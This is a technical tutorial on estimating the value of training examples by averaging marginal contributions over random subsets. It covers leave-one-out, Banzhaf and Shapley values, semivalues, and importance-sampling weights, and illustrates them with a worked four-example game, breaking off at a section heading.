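# Estimating the value of training examples over random subsets: importance sampling and its variance

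## What it means to value a training example over random subsets

Data attribution is the branch of machine learning that traces a model's behaviour back to its training data. Developers often want to know which training examples, such as labelled photographs or passages of text, account for a particular wrong answer or a good test score. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, which describes an open-source library of attribution methods, describe the goal as finding the causal effect of each training item on the behaviour of interest. This helps people find mislabelled examples, spot data that an attacker planted, choose material for the next model and decide what to pay data suppliers. Work on payment is usually called "data valuation", though Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, use "data valuation" and "data attribution" interchangeably for methods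 that average over subsets of the data.

The value of a training example depends on the rest of the training data, the learning algorithm and the measure of performance (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019, *What is your data worth?*). For example, a patient's record might help a lot in predicting who will develop heart disease but much less in predicting the age at which it starts.

### One comparison, and how it misleads

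The utility U(S) of a subset S is a number that measures the behaviour of a model trained only on S. Many researchers use accuracy on test examples kept out of training, but U can also be a loss, which grows as predictions get worse. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, mostly use a narrower measure, the score that a classifier assigns to one label for one image. A helpful example raises accuracy and lowers loss, so readers need to know which U was used to interpret the sign of an example's value.

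The marginal contribution of example i to a subset S that lacks it is

U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S),

the change in utility when i joins S. The two training sets, S and S ∪ {i}, form a subset pair. They differ in example i and nothing else.

The obvious choice of S is all the other training data. The leave-one-out value of i is then the difference between the results of training on all n examples and training without i. It measures what would change if someone deleted only this example. Computing it for every example takes n + 1 trainings.

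Leave-one-out values can miss the contribution of examples that resemble one another. Suppose a training set contains three duplicates, A1, A2 and A3, and one different example, C. Utility is 0.6 if any duplicate is present, plus 0.2 if C is present, so a model trained on all four scores 0.8 and a model trained on nothing scores 0. Deleting A1 leaves the score at 0.8 because A2 and A3 remain, so the leave-one-out value of A1 is 0. The same is true of A2 and A3. But deleting all three lowers the score to 0.2, so together they contribute 0.6.

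That zero correctly answers a narrow question, but it doesn't mean that A1 had no part in the model's score, and throwing out every example with a zero would be a mistake.

Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, prove a general version for data that fall into groups of interchangeable points, where the model learns as much from one point as from its whole group. A point then adds the full value of its group if no other member is already present, and nothing otherwise, so every point with at least one duplicate has a leave-one-out value of exactly zero. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) gives a small example with a neural network and a dataset that has 256 possible subsets. Removing any one point from a cluster of several did not change the network's decision boundary, and only the point that formed a cluster by itself had a nonzero leave-one-out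 value.

Something similar happens in real training sets, though they are messier. Lin and colleagues planted poisoned examples in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, and trained models on random subsets of the poisoned data. Their U was the score a model gave the wrong label on a poisoned test image. Randomly dropping up to half the training data did not change U, which implies that the leave-one-out values were close to zero. But U rose from about zero on very small subsets to about one on large ones, so some examples must have mattered. They mattered in subsets holding somewhere between 10% and 50% of the data, a range nobody could have known beforehand.

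Kwon and Zou (2022), in *Beta Shapley*, looked at how the same effect varies with subset size. They took sets of 200 examples, flipped 10% of the labels, and averaged marginal contributions separately for each subset size. In small subsets, the averages for mislabelled examples were well separated from those for correctly labelled ones. Above a size of about 150, the two groups' confidence bands overlapped in every dataset.

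Ghorbani and Zou used leave-one-out values to decide which examples to check first for wrong labels. This worked reasonably well with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, but with two other models it did about as well as checking in random order.

### Averaging over random subsets

Alternatively, we can average A1's contribution over many subsets. The four-example game has few enough subsets to list them all.

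| Subset S | U(S) | U(S ∪ {A1}) | Marginal contribution of A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty set | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| {A2} | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| {A3} | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| {C} | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| {A2, A3} | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| {A2, C} | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| {A3, C} | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| {A2, A3, C} | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The leave-one-out value is the last row and ignores the other seven. An average over subsets uses every row to which it gives some probability:

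value of i = Σ P(S) × [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that lack i, and P, the target distribution, fixes how much each subset counts. If all eight are equally likely, A1 has a value of 1.2/8 = 0.15. This choice gives the Banzhaf value; the better-known Shapley value spreads the probability differently and gives 0.2. Example C adds 0.2 to every subset it joins, so its value is 0.2 under any target distribution at all. The leave-one-out value is itself a special case, with all the probability on the largest subset.

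An average also hides something. A1 never contributes 0.15 to anything: it contributes 0.6 or nothing.

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) use a thought experiment to show why the best size for the random subsets depends on the image being classified. Their first case is a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If every subset holds nearly all the training data, every model will be trained on plenty of similar images and will classify the photograph correctly. No single training image will then seem to matter, even if the group matters a great deal. Smaller subsets sometimes leave out the whole group, so the model's performance varies and each image in the group is credited with a share of the effect. Larger subsets work better for an unusual photograph that depends on just a few training images. Small subsets would usually lack those few, and their effect could get lost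 among the effects of the many other absent images.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used random subsets for a different reason, to reduce computation. They wanted leave-one-out values. Because training is itself random, a usable estimate needs repeated runs for each example, and they estimated that 50,000 examples would require millions of training runs. Training a few thousand models is enough to estimate a closely related quantity, an average over random subsets, for all the examples at once.

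Averaging over subsets is meant to address redundancy among examples, but noise in training is a separate problem that can still make the values unstable. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) computed leave-one-out and Shapley values for CIFAR-10 images five times, changing only the random seed used in training. The average correlation between the rankings from different runs was only 0.038 for Shapley values, compared with about 0.001 for leave-one-out values.

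### Estimating the average

An exact calculation needs U for every subset that can occur, with and without example i. If every subset has nonzero probability, that means 2ⁿ training runs, which is 16 for the four-example game, about a million for 20 examples and about a trillion for 40. Ilyas and colleagues could train 40,000 image classifiers a day with heavily optimised code on a machine with eight graphics processors. At that rate, a trillion runs would take about 75,000 years, though runs on so few examples would be faster.

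Monte Carlo estimation replaces the full sum with an average of K sampled marginal contributions. Each contribution comes from drawing a subset at random from the target distribution and training both models of that subset pair.

Repeating the whole procedure would give a somewhat different answer each time. The bias is the difference between the average of these answers and the true value. The variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their average. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and it measures the spread of the answers in the same units as U.

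In the four-example game with all eight subsets equally likely, a single draw for A1 gives 0.6 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. The long-run average is 0.15, which is A1's value, so the estimate is unbiased. One draw has a variance of 0.6² × 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.0675. Averaging K independent draws divides the variance by K, so the standard error is about 0.26/√K, and halving it takes four times as many draws. With four draws the standard error is 0.13, nearly as large as the value, and all four draws are zero about 32% of the time. A hundred draws, which require 200 trainings, reduce the standard error to 0.026.

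More draws do not remove bias, which a shortcut can introduce. Ghorbani and Zou add examples to the training set one at a time in random order. Once the score is within a chosen tolerance of the full-data score, they stop training and record zero for all the remaining examples. In the four-example game, with a very loose tolerance of 0.25, training would stop after a single duplicate, because that brings the score to 0.6 and the full-data score is 0.8. C would then be credited with 0.2 only when it came first, which happens in a quarter of the orders, so its estimate would settle at 0.05 however long the procedure ran. Practical tolerances are tighter and introduce less bias, but Deng and colleagues still count the loss of unbiasedness as a drawback of the shortcut.

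### Drawing from one distribution to learn about another

Sometimes the draws come from a distribution other than the target. A researcher may already have thousands of models trained on random halves of a dataset but want a value that requires subsets of other sizes. Or the researcher may want to concentrate on the subsets where adding the example makes a difference, which for A1 are only the empty set and {C}. Importance sampling makes such draws usable by multiplying each result by an importance weight, the target probability divided by the sampling probability, so that over-represented subsets count less and under-represented ones count more.

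Pollsters routinely oversample small groups and then correct for it with weights. Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results* describes a June 2016 survey designed to study Hispanic Americans in detail. They made up about 15% of the population, so an ordinary sample would have included too few of them. The pollsters instead interviewed 543 Hispanic respondents out of 2,245, or 24%. Without weighting, the extra interviews would have skewed national estimates. Dividing each group's target share by its sampled share gives a weight of about 0.62 for each Hispanic respondent and about 1.12 for everyone else, which restores the population's proportions. If 60% of Hispanic respondents and 40% of the others favoured a policy, the unweighted estimate of support would be 44.8%, and weighting would correct it to 43%.

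Weights this close to 1 do little harm. But if a poll of 2,000 people reached only 20 members of a group that makes up 15% of the population, each of the 20 would have a weight of 15. If one of them changed their mind, the national figure would move by 0.75 percentage points, about seventeen times as much as if anyone else did. The estimate would still be unbiased, but it would depend heavily on 20 people's answers, and another poll of the same design could give quite a different result. Weighting can't correct for a group the poll could never reach, so every case that counts under the target distribution needs some chance of being sampled.

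Owen (2018) writes in his lecture slides, *Monte Carlo*, that importance sampling can turn an intractable problem into an easy one when done well, but can also give infinite variance. With a finite training set and a bounded utility, the variance is finite as long as the sampler can reach every subset that contributes to the value, but it can still be large enough to make the estimate useless.

### Notation

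A subset S never includes example i, so its size s ranges from 0 to n − 1. The right-hand column applies the symbols to the four-example game, where all eight subsets are equally likely under the target distribution.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the four-example game |
|---|---|---|
| n | number of training examples | 4 |
| s | number of examples in S, without i | 0, 1, 2 or 3 |
| p_s | target probability of one particular subset of size s | 1/8 |
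| m_s | total target probability of size s | 1/8, 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 |
| r_s | total probability of size s when sampling subset pairs | 1/4 each, if the sampler picks every size equally often |
| ω_s = m_s/r_s | importance weight, for pairs drawn uniformly within each size | 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 |
| t | inclusion rate, the probability with which each example independently enters a random training set | t = 1/2 makes all eight subsets equally likely |

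There are "n − 1 choose s" subsets of size s that lack example i, and m_s is that number times p_s.

Papers number the sizes differently, so it is easy to be off by one when copying a formula. Ghorbani and Zou leave example i out of the count, as do Lin and colleagues. Wang and Jia, Kwon and Zou, and Deng and colleagues include i and let the size run from 1 to n, so their size k corresponds to s = k − 1. Feldman and Zhang also include i, and they write the size as m, which is unrelated to m_s. When the count includes i, "size 1" means that A1 joins the empty set and contributes 0.6, whereas when the count excludes i, it means that A1 joins one other example and contributes 0.2 on average.

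## Choosing the behaviour and the distribution of subsets

The behaviour that U measures and the target distribution over subsets together define a training example's value. These choices come first because better sampling can make an estimate of that value more precise, but can't turn it into an estimate of a different value.

Most methods use target distributions in which all subsets of the same size are equally likely, so p_s replaces P(S) in the general formula:

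value of i = Σ p_s × [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)].

Collecting the subsets of each size gives an equivalent form,

value of i = Σ m_s × (average marginal contribution of i to subsets of size s),

so choosing a distribution comes down to dividing one unit of probability among n sizes.

### The semivalue family

Suppose each example other than i enters S independently with probability t. A particular subset of size s then has probability tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ. The weighted Banzhaf value of i is its average marginal contribution under this distribution. Semivalues are mixtures of weighted Banzhaf values over different probabilities t.

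| Value | Distribution of t | p_s | m_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | always 1 | 1 if s = n − 1, otherwise 0 | 1 if s = n − 1, otherwise 0 |
| Banzhaf | always 1/2 | 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ | (n−1 choose s)/2ⁿ⁻¹ |
| Weighted Banzhaf | one fixed rate t | tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ | (n−1 choose s) × tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ |
| Shapley | uniform from 0 to 1 | 1/[n × (n−1 choose s)] | 1/n |
| Beta(α, β) Shapley | density proportional to tᵝ⁻¹(1 − t)ᵅ⁻¹ | B(s + β, n − 1 − s + α)/B(α, β) | (n−1 choose s) × p_s |

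B is the beta function, B(a, b) = ∫ xᵃ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹ dx, with x running from 0 to 1.

The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same probability, so it favours the sizes that have the most subsets. With 1,000 examples, more than 99% of its probability falls on sizes between 450 and 550. The Shapley value gives every size the same probability, 0.001, so any one subset of three examples gets far more weight than any one subset of 500.

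Kwon and Zou introduced the Beta Shapley values to let users shift the weight towards small or large subsets. Beta(1, 1) is the Shapley value. Raising α favours small subsets. Under Beta(16, 1), t averages 1/17, so with 200 examples the average subset holds about 12. Raising β favours large subsets and eventually approaches leave-one-out. Statisticians usually write the two parameters of a beta distribution in the opposite order, and Lin and colleagues give the correspondence without swapping them, so it's worth checking which subset sizes a given formula favours. The word "weight" can also be misread, because Kwon and Zou, like Wang and Jia, use it for n × p_s, which for the Shapley value is neither p_s nor m_s.

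Not every choice of m_s gives a semivalue in this strict sense. In *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, Li and Yu (2023) state the extra condition, which they call consistency: adding an example that never affects U should leave the other examples' values unchanged. For example, when n = 3, no mixture over t can average only over subsets of size 1, because any rate strictly between 0 and 1 also produces subsets of sizes 0 and 2, while a rate of 0 or 1 never produces size 1. Fixed-size averages are still usable, and in a large dataset they differ little from averages at a single fixed t, whose subsets are all nearly the same size.

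### The average marginal effect and the Shapley value

Lin and colleagues arrived at the same family from randomised experiments. Their average marginal effect (AME) is

AME of i = E[U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)],

where the expectation covers a two-step draw. First draw t from a chosen distribution, then include each example other than i with probability t. They focus on a short grid of rates, which they use in a regression to estimate the effects of all the examples together.

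They also proved that the AME becomes the Shapley value when t is uniform between 0 and 1. Their proof uses a known property of the beta-binomial distribution, but a ranking argument gets there without calculus:

1. Give each of the n examples, including i, its own random number, uniform between 0 and 1. Let t be the number that i receives.
2. Put another example into S if its number is below t. For a given t, each of the others enters with probability t, independently of the rest, exactly as in the AME.
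3. The size of S is the number of examples with smaller numbers than i's. All n numbers come from the same distribution, so i is equally likely to have the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. Each size from 0 to n − 1 therefore has probability m_s = 1/n.
4. The procedure treats the other examples alike, so the (n−1 choose s) subsets of size s share that 1/n equally. Each has probability p_s = 1/[n × (n−1 choose s)], which is the Shapley formula.

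Integrating over t confirms that the four subset sizes are equally likely in the four-example game. The total probability of size 1 is 3∫t(1 − t)² dt = 3/12 = 1/4, and each of the other three sizes also has probability 1/4.

Sorting the examples by their random numbers puts them in a random order, and S is the set of examples that come before i. This is why Ghorbani and Zou could estimate Shapley values by adding examples one at a time in random order.

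### The four-example game again

A1 contributes 0.6 only when both of its duplicates are absent. At inclusion rate t, this happens with probability (1 − t)², so A1's expected contribution is 0.6(1 − t)². Averaging this over t from 0 to 1 gives 0.6/3 = 0.2, which is A1's Shapley value. C's expected contribution is 0.2 at every inclusion rate.

| Value | A1 (also A2 and A3) | C | Sum over all four |
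|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, t = 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, t = 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.2 | 0.218 |
| Beta(1, 4) Shapley | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Banzhaf, t = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| Shapley | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Beta(4, 1) Shapley | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, t = 0.1 | 0.486 | 0.2 | 1.658 |

A1 is worth more than C at rates below about 0.42, and less at rates above it. Both rankings are correct, because A1 is the better example to add to a nearly empty dataset and C is the better one to keep in a nearly full one.

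A grid only approximates the Shapley value. Rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, equally weighted, would put A1 at 0.18.

### Which axioms hold, and whether efficiency matters

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that his value is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1981) showed in *Value theory without efficiency* that removing one of these axioms, efficiency, gives the class of values called semivalues.

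Every value in the table satisfies the other axioms. Symmetry means that interchangeable examples, such as A1 and A2, get the same value. Under the dummy axiom, an example that always adds the same amount has that amount as its value, which is why C gets 0.2 in every row. Positivity means that an example that never lowers U can't have a negative value. Linearity means that if U is the average of several measures, such as correctness on each of 1,000 test images, an example's value for U is the average of its values for those measures.

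Efficiency requires the values to add up to U for the full training set minus U for the empty set. Only the Shapley row does this, with a sum of 0.8. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) notes that the Shapley value is the only semivalue with this property. The leave-one-out values add up to a quarter of the required total, and the values at t = 0.1 add up to more than twice that total.

Rescaling the Banzhaf values to add up to 0.8 breaks the dummy axiom. Multiplying them by 0.8/0.65 gives about 0.185 for each duplicate and 0.246 for C, but C contributes exactly 0.2 whatever else is present.

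Whether efficiency matters depends on how the values are used. Kwon and Zou argue that it is not essential in machine learning, because multiplying all the values by a positive constant leaves their order unchanged, and order is all that's needed to find bad data. Wang and Jia add that utility is often not directly related to money, so there may be no total to divide. In a report on the original work, Neyman, Dubey and Weber call efficiency a natural requirement when the aim is to describe fair division. It seems right to require it only for that purpose. Someone splitting a fixed payment among data suppliers needs shares that add up to the payment, but someone asking why a model misread a photograph does not, and so has no reason to prefer the Shapley value for its efficiency.

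### What subset size does to the values

The early evidence favoured small and medium subsets. In Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 poisoning case, removing up to half the data changed nothing. The Banzhaf value would be a poor choice there, because nearly all its subsets hold about half the data, at the edge of the range where removal had any effect. Lin and colleagues concluded that t should cover a wide range, but their evidence was one plot of one attack.

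Kwon and Zou made a more general case. For each subset size, they divided the expected magnitude of an example's average marginal contribution by the standard deviation of that average when the rest of the dataset is redrawn. In simulations with n = 500, for both regression and classification, this signal-to-noise ratio generally fell as the subsets grew. They also derived a formula for the variance, but the proof covers only subset sizes that grow more slowly than the square root of n, which is about 22 for n = 500. For larger sizes, their case depends on the simulations and on the overlap they found between mislabelled and correctly labelled examples in sets of 200.

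They then compared how well the values found flipped labels in 15 datasets, using logistic regression. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are truly mislabelled with the share of mislabelled examples found, averaged 0.458 for Beta(16, 1), 0.411 for Shapley and 0.178 for leave-one-out. Using only subsets of one example gave 0.442, lower than Beta(16, 1), because training often failed on so little data. When they removed the lowest-valued examples from the full dataset one after another, the Shapley value did slightly better than Beta(16, 1). They attributed this to large subsets, which matter more when removal starts from the full dataset.

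Later work confirmed that contributions shrink as the dataset grows, but did not show that small subsets are generally better. In *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024) fitted the expected contribution of each example to a dataset of size k as c/kᵅ, where c and α differ between examples (this α is unrelated to the one in Beta Shapley). They averaged thousands of marginal contributions per example for three simple model types on three datasets, over sizes from 100 to 1,000. The formula explained between 93% and 99% of the variation. The exponents were most often between 1 and 1.5 but varied a lot.

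When the contributions of examples shrink with k at different exponents, their ranking changes as k grows. Suppose one example contributes 1/k^1.5 and another contributes 0.05/k. The first is worth twice as much as the second at k = 100, they are equal at k = 400, and beyond that the second is worth more.

Covert and colleagues tested this by choosing 20 new examples to add to an existing dataset. When the dataset had 100 CIFAR-10 images, adding the examples predicted to be best at that size raised accuracy by an average of 3.28 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for those with the highest Shapley values and 2.01 for random ones. When it had 1,000 images, the examples chosen for size 100 added only 0.05 points, about the same as random ones, while those chosen for size 1,000 added 0.17 and those with the highest Shapley values added 0.18. On MiniBooNE, a physics dataset, the choice of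 size made almost no difference. The models were small and used features from pretrained networks, so it is an open question whether the same exponents hold for large networks trained from scratch.

Covert and colleagues also found that individual sampled contributions vary most in small subsets. This is compatible with Kwon and Zou's result, because Covert and colleagues measured the spread of single contributions, while Kwon and Zou compared the size of an average contribution with how much that average would change in another dataset. Small subsets can therefore give a stronger signal and still need many draws to measure it.

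Li and Yu compared weighted Banzhaf values at different rates with the better-known semivalues for finding wrong labels and for giving consistent rankings. A weighted Banzhaf value was often best, but the best rate varied between experiments, and no semivalue was best in all of them. Beta(16, 1) is therefore only a reasonable first guess for finding label errors.

### How much depends on the choice of behaviour

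The distribution has a formula that a reader can check, but defining U involves many smaller decisions that often go unreported. Diehl and Wilson (2025) argue in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that reasonable people could make these decisions differently, get exactly the same final model and end up with very different values. They study three such decisions.

One choice is how to handle subsets too small to train on. An ordinary linear regression with 100 input variables has no unique solution on fewer than 100 records, so the analyst has to decide how to define U there. They could switch to another fitting method or count the subset as worthless. Diehl and Wilson point out that OpenDataVal, a widely used software package, by default ignores subsets of fewer than five examples, whatever the dataset.

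The four-example game shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a single example is too little to train on, so U is 0 for every subset of size 1 and unchanged for larger ones. The full model still scores 0.8, but A1 and C, which were tied at a Shapley value of 0.2, now get about 0.167 and 0.3. C's value rises because it now gets credit for bringing some subsets up to the minimum size and still adds 0.2 to the larger ones. The effect is exaggerated in a game this small, but the Shapley value always puts about 10% of its probability on subsets smaller than a tenth of the data. The Banzhaf value puts practically none there once n is in the hundreds, and leave-one-out puts none there.

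Another decision is the scale of the score. Mean squared error and root mean squared error rank models in the same order, but they can give training examples different relative values. An example that cuts the mean squared error from 100 to 81 has a value of 19 on that scale, and one that cuts it from 4 to 1 has a value of 3. With root mean squared error, each has a value of 1.

The last is how to weigh false positives against false negatives, where the true costs are rarely known.

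Diehl and Wilson varied each decision separately on three classification tasks and two regression tasks. They scaled the Shapley values to average 1 per example. In a credit dataset, changing only the treatment of small subsets could raise the median example's value by about 5, and some examples' values by as much as 15. The Banzhaf rankings were much more stable under that change, but about as unstable as the Shapley rankings when the other two decisions were varied. Between 2% and 5% of examples could move in or out of the lowest-ranked tenth, which someone cleaning a dataset might throw away.

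They also proved that a dishonest valuer could exploit this with little computation. The valuer can compute the average contributions once for each subset size, recombine them under many candidate rules for small subsets, and report the one that most favours a chosen group of suppliers.

These figures compare the best and worst outcomes for each example over a set of candidate utilities, so they show how much the choice of utility can change a value. A typical change would be smaller. The objection is still serious for payments. It matters less for a question about a single prediction, where the behaviour is already specified, though the scale must still be chosen. Raising the probability of a label from 0.01 to 0.02 reduces the usual logarithmic loss by 0.69, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51, an equal gain in probability, reduces it by 0.02.

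Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) come closest to a reply in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, and they mostly agree. They independently found the same sensitivity to the choice of U and proposed a way to measure it. They computed values for 100 training examples from each of eight datasets, once with accuracy as U and once with the F1 score. They then compared the two rankings by Kendall correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. For Shapley values, the correlation was 0.95 on a breast cancer dataset, but −0.19 on Titanic passenger data and −0.47 on credit data. A negative correlation means that examples ranked high under accuracy tend to rank low under F1, even though both are standard measures for the same task.

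The Banzhaf value did much better on those last two datasets, at 0.94 and 0.87. Tamine and colleagues attribute the Titanic result to subset size, because the two measures agreed best in medium-sized subsets, where the Banzhaf value puts most of its weight. On another dataset, Pol, the Banzhaf value did worse than the Shapley value, at 0.40 against 0.67.

One proposed check treats each possible utility as a mixture of two basic measures and calculates how far the mixture can shift before a given number of pairs of examples swap places in the ranking. Once the values have been computed, the check requires hardly any further computation. Users can detect a fragile ranking with it, but they can't use it to decide which utility to use.

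A broad measure such as overall accuracy is also a problem because it combines several tasks. All four examples in the original game have a Shapley value of 0.2, so the values don't help in choosing the best two, even though A1 and C together score 0.8 while A1 and A2 score 0.6. In *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) say this kind of overlap is why picking the highest-valued examples sometimes works no better than picking at random. They recommend computing values separately for each validation example, with U equal to 1 if the model classifies it correctly and 0 otherwise. They prove that the sum of a subset's Shapley values is then a good guide to its utility, assuming each training example only ever helps or only ever hurts that prediction. They report that violations of this assumption were rare in their data.

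Some interactions between examples remain undetected even after narrowing the behaviour or changing the distribution. Suppose we change a utility U by adding 1 whenever a and b are both present and another 1 whenever c and d are, then subtracting 1 whenever a and c are both present and another 1 whenever b and d are. Each of the four examples belongs to one helpful pair and one harmful pair, and their effects cancel on average at every subset size. *What Semivalues Cannot See* (Fried, 2026) uses this pattern to show that two different utilities can give every example the same value under every semivalue. With 20 examples, a utility can have 1,048,575 independent components, but all the semivalues combined determine only 381 of them. Finding out which pairs work together requires measuring pairs directly.

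### Matching the distribution to the question

The leave-one-out value suits questions about deleting a single record from the present dataset.

A single fixed rate t is the natural choice for estimating what an example would add to a dataset of a particular size. With 50,000 examples, t = 0.1 gives subsets of about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 67. Covert and colleagues' experiment suggests that this suits someone deciding what to collect next. In that case, t should make the subsets about as large as the dataset they already have.

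To find mislabelled examples, a sensible start is to put more weight on small subsets, provided that models can still learn something from them. The best choice varies, so Li and Yu (2024) suggest in *One Sample Fits All* that users may need to estimate several values and keep the one that performs best. Users can compare the values by flipping some labels on purpose and checking how well each value identifies the flipped examples. If training is noisy, the Banzhaf value is also worth trying, because Wang and Jia found its rankings more robust to noise.

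The Shapley value suits dividing a payment because it is the only semivalue whose shares add up to the total. The parties should agree on U, including its scale and the rule for small subsets, before anyone computes a value. They should also see how the shares change under the alternatives they rejected.

Explaining one prediction is harder, because nobody knows in advance whether the cause is a single training example or a thousand similar ones. A broad range of rates is therefore safest, and the result for each rate is worth keeping along with the overall average. For example, A1 and C have the same Shapley value, but A1's average effect falls from 0.486 at t = 0.1 to 0.006 at t = 0.9 while C's stays at 0.2, which shows that A1 has duplicates.

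## Sampling subset pairs and weighting them

The behaviour U and the size probabilities m_s define an example's value. The most direct way to estimate it is to train models in pairs. For example i:

1. Draw a size s between 0 and n − 1, giving each size probability r_s.
2. Draw S uniformly from the subsets of that size that lack i.
3. Train one model on S and another on S ∪ {i}, and record U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S).
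4. Multiply this difference by the importance weight ω_s = m_s/r_s.
5. Repeat K times and average the K results.

This is the pair estimator. If r_s equals m_s at every size, all the weights are 1 and the result is an ordinary average.

To see that the estimator is unbiased, note that steps 1 and 2 pick any particular subset of size s with probability r_s/(n−1 choose s). The expected result of one repetition is therefore

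Σ r_s/(n−1 choose s) × m_s/r_s × [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)]

= Σ m_s/(n−1 choose s) × [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)]

= Σ p_s × [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)],

where each sum runs over all subsets S that lack i. The last line is the definition of i's value. The sampling probabilities cancel, so they affect how much the estimate varies but not what it averages to.

*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) gives a more general form in which subsets of the same size can have different probabilities of being drawn. The weight is then p_s divided by the probability of drawing that subset.

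### The four-example game with weights

Suppose a researcher draws each of the eight subsets of A2, A3 and C with probability 1/8 but wants A1's Shapley value. Sizes 0 to 3 then have probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, while the Shapley value gives each size probability 1/4. The weights are therefore 2, 2/3, 2/3 and 2.

| Subset S | Weight | Contribution of A1 | Weighted contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
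| empty set | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| {C} | 2/3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| {A2} | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| {A3} | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| {A2, A3} | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| {A2, C} | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| {A3, C} | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| {A2, A3, C} | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The mean of the last column is (1.2 + 0.4)/8 = 0.2, which is A1's Shapley value. Without the weights the mean would be 0.15, the Banzhaf value.

After weighting, the contribution from a single draw can differ from what the example added to the subset. One draw in eight gives A1 a weighted contribution of 1.2, although no model in the game scores above 0.8. C adds 0.2 to every subset, but its weighted contribution in any one draw is either 0.4 or about 0.13.

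### Why sample from a different distribution

One reason is to reduce training. A researcher who already has models trained on random halves of a dataset can use each as one member of a new pair. The researcher then trains only the other member, adding i to the training set if it was absent or removing it if it was present. This halves the number of new models to train. Two existing models rarely form a pair, because two random halves of a large dataset almost never differ in exactly one example.

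Another reason is to estimate several values from one set of runs, since no single semivalue is best for every task.

The third is to spend the training budget on subsets where the example makes a difference. According to Owen, the ideal sampler draws each case with probability proportional to its target probability times the magnitude of the result. For A1's Shapley value, that means drawing the empty set three-quarters of the time and {C} the rest of the time. Both weights are then 1/3, so every draw gives 0.6/3 = 0.2. Designing this sampler requires already knowing A1's contributions, so in practice researchers can only favour the subset sizes they expect to be informative.

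The two distributions can also differ by accident. Owen sampling, which Okhrati and Lipani introduced in 2021, estimates Shapley values using inclusion rates on an evenly spaced grid from 0 to 1. *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values* (Pollmann and Staudacher, 2026) shows that it is biased. The paper's counterexample has three players (here, training examples) and a utility of 1 if at least two are present and 0 otherwise. A player contributes 1 when joining exactly one other player and 0 otherwise, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. With inclusion rates of 0, 1/2 and 1, the method draws exactly one of the other two players only one-sixth of the time, so its estimate converges to 1/6.

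Giving those draws a weight of (1/3)/(1/6) = 2 would correct the error. Pollmann and Staudacher analyse a simpler remedy, which is to draw t at random from the whole interval. A finer grid reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

### Subsets the sampler never draws

Weighting relies on the support condition, which requires every subset with positive target probability to have a positive probability of being sampled. Owen states a slightly weaker condition that exempts cases where the result is zero, and A1's ideal sampler relies on that exemption. Covering every subset in the target is safer because we usually don't know which results are zero.

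Suppose the sampler in the four-example game never draws the empty set, perhaps because the training code fails on empty data. The estimate of A1's Shapley value then omits A1's largest contribution and converges to 0.05 instead of 0.2. C's estimate converges to 0.15, which is also wrong. Drawing more subsets reduces the variance of both estimates but doesn't correct these errors.

The average weight can be used to check whether the sampler misses part of the target distribution. Its expected value is the share of the target distribution that the sampler can reach, which should be 1. Here it would settle at 0.75, because the missing size carries a quarter of the Shapley probability. The check measures only the missing probability, and an example can lose a larger share of its value, as A1 does here by losing three-quarters.

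Default settings like OpenDataVal's five-example minimum, which Diehl and Wilson criticised, can create such gaps. With 200 examples, leaving out every subset S with fewer than five examples removes only 2.5% of the probability for the Shapley value, but about 32% for Beta(16, 1), which puts far more weight on small subsets. A user who thinks tiny subsets are meaningless may want to leave them out, but should then report a value with a different target distribution.

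A sampler can also meet the condition in principle and still miss most of the target distribution. The introductory example for pyDVL, another data valuation package, estimates Shapley values for 90 flowers, 60% of the iris dataset, using uniform sampling and at least 1,000 updates per flower. More than 99% of the subsets of the other 89 flowers contain between 30 and 59 flowers, but the Shapley value puts two-thirds of its probability on other sizes. A correctly weighted estimate is unbiased because every subset could occur. However, 1,000 draws will usually include only one or two from outside that range, and the average weight over all the draws will often be closer to a third than to 1. The missing probability is on rare subsets with enormous weights, which almost no run will include.

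### Reweighting stored results

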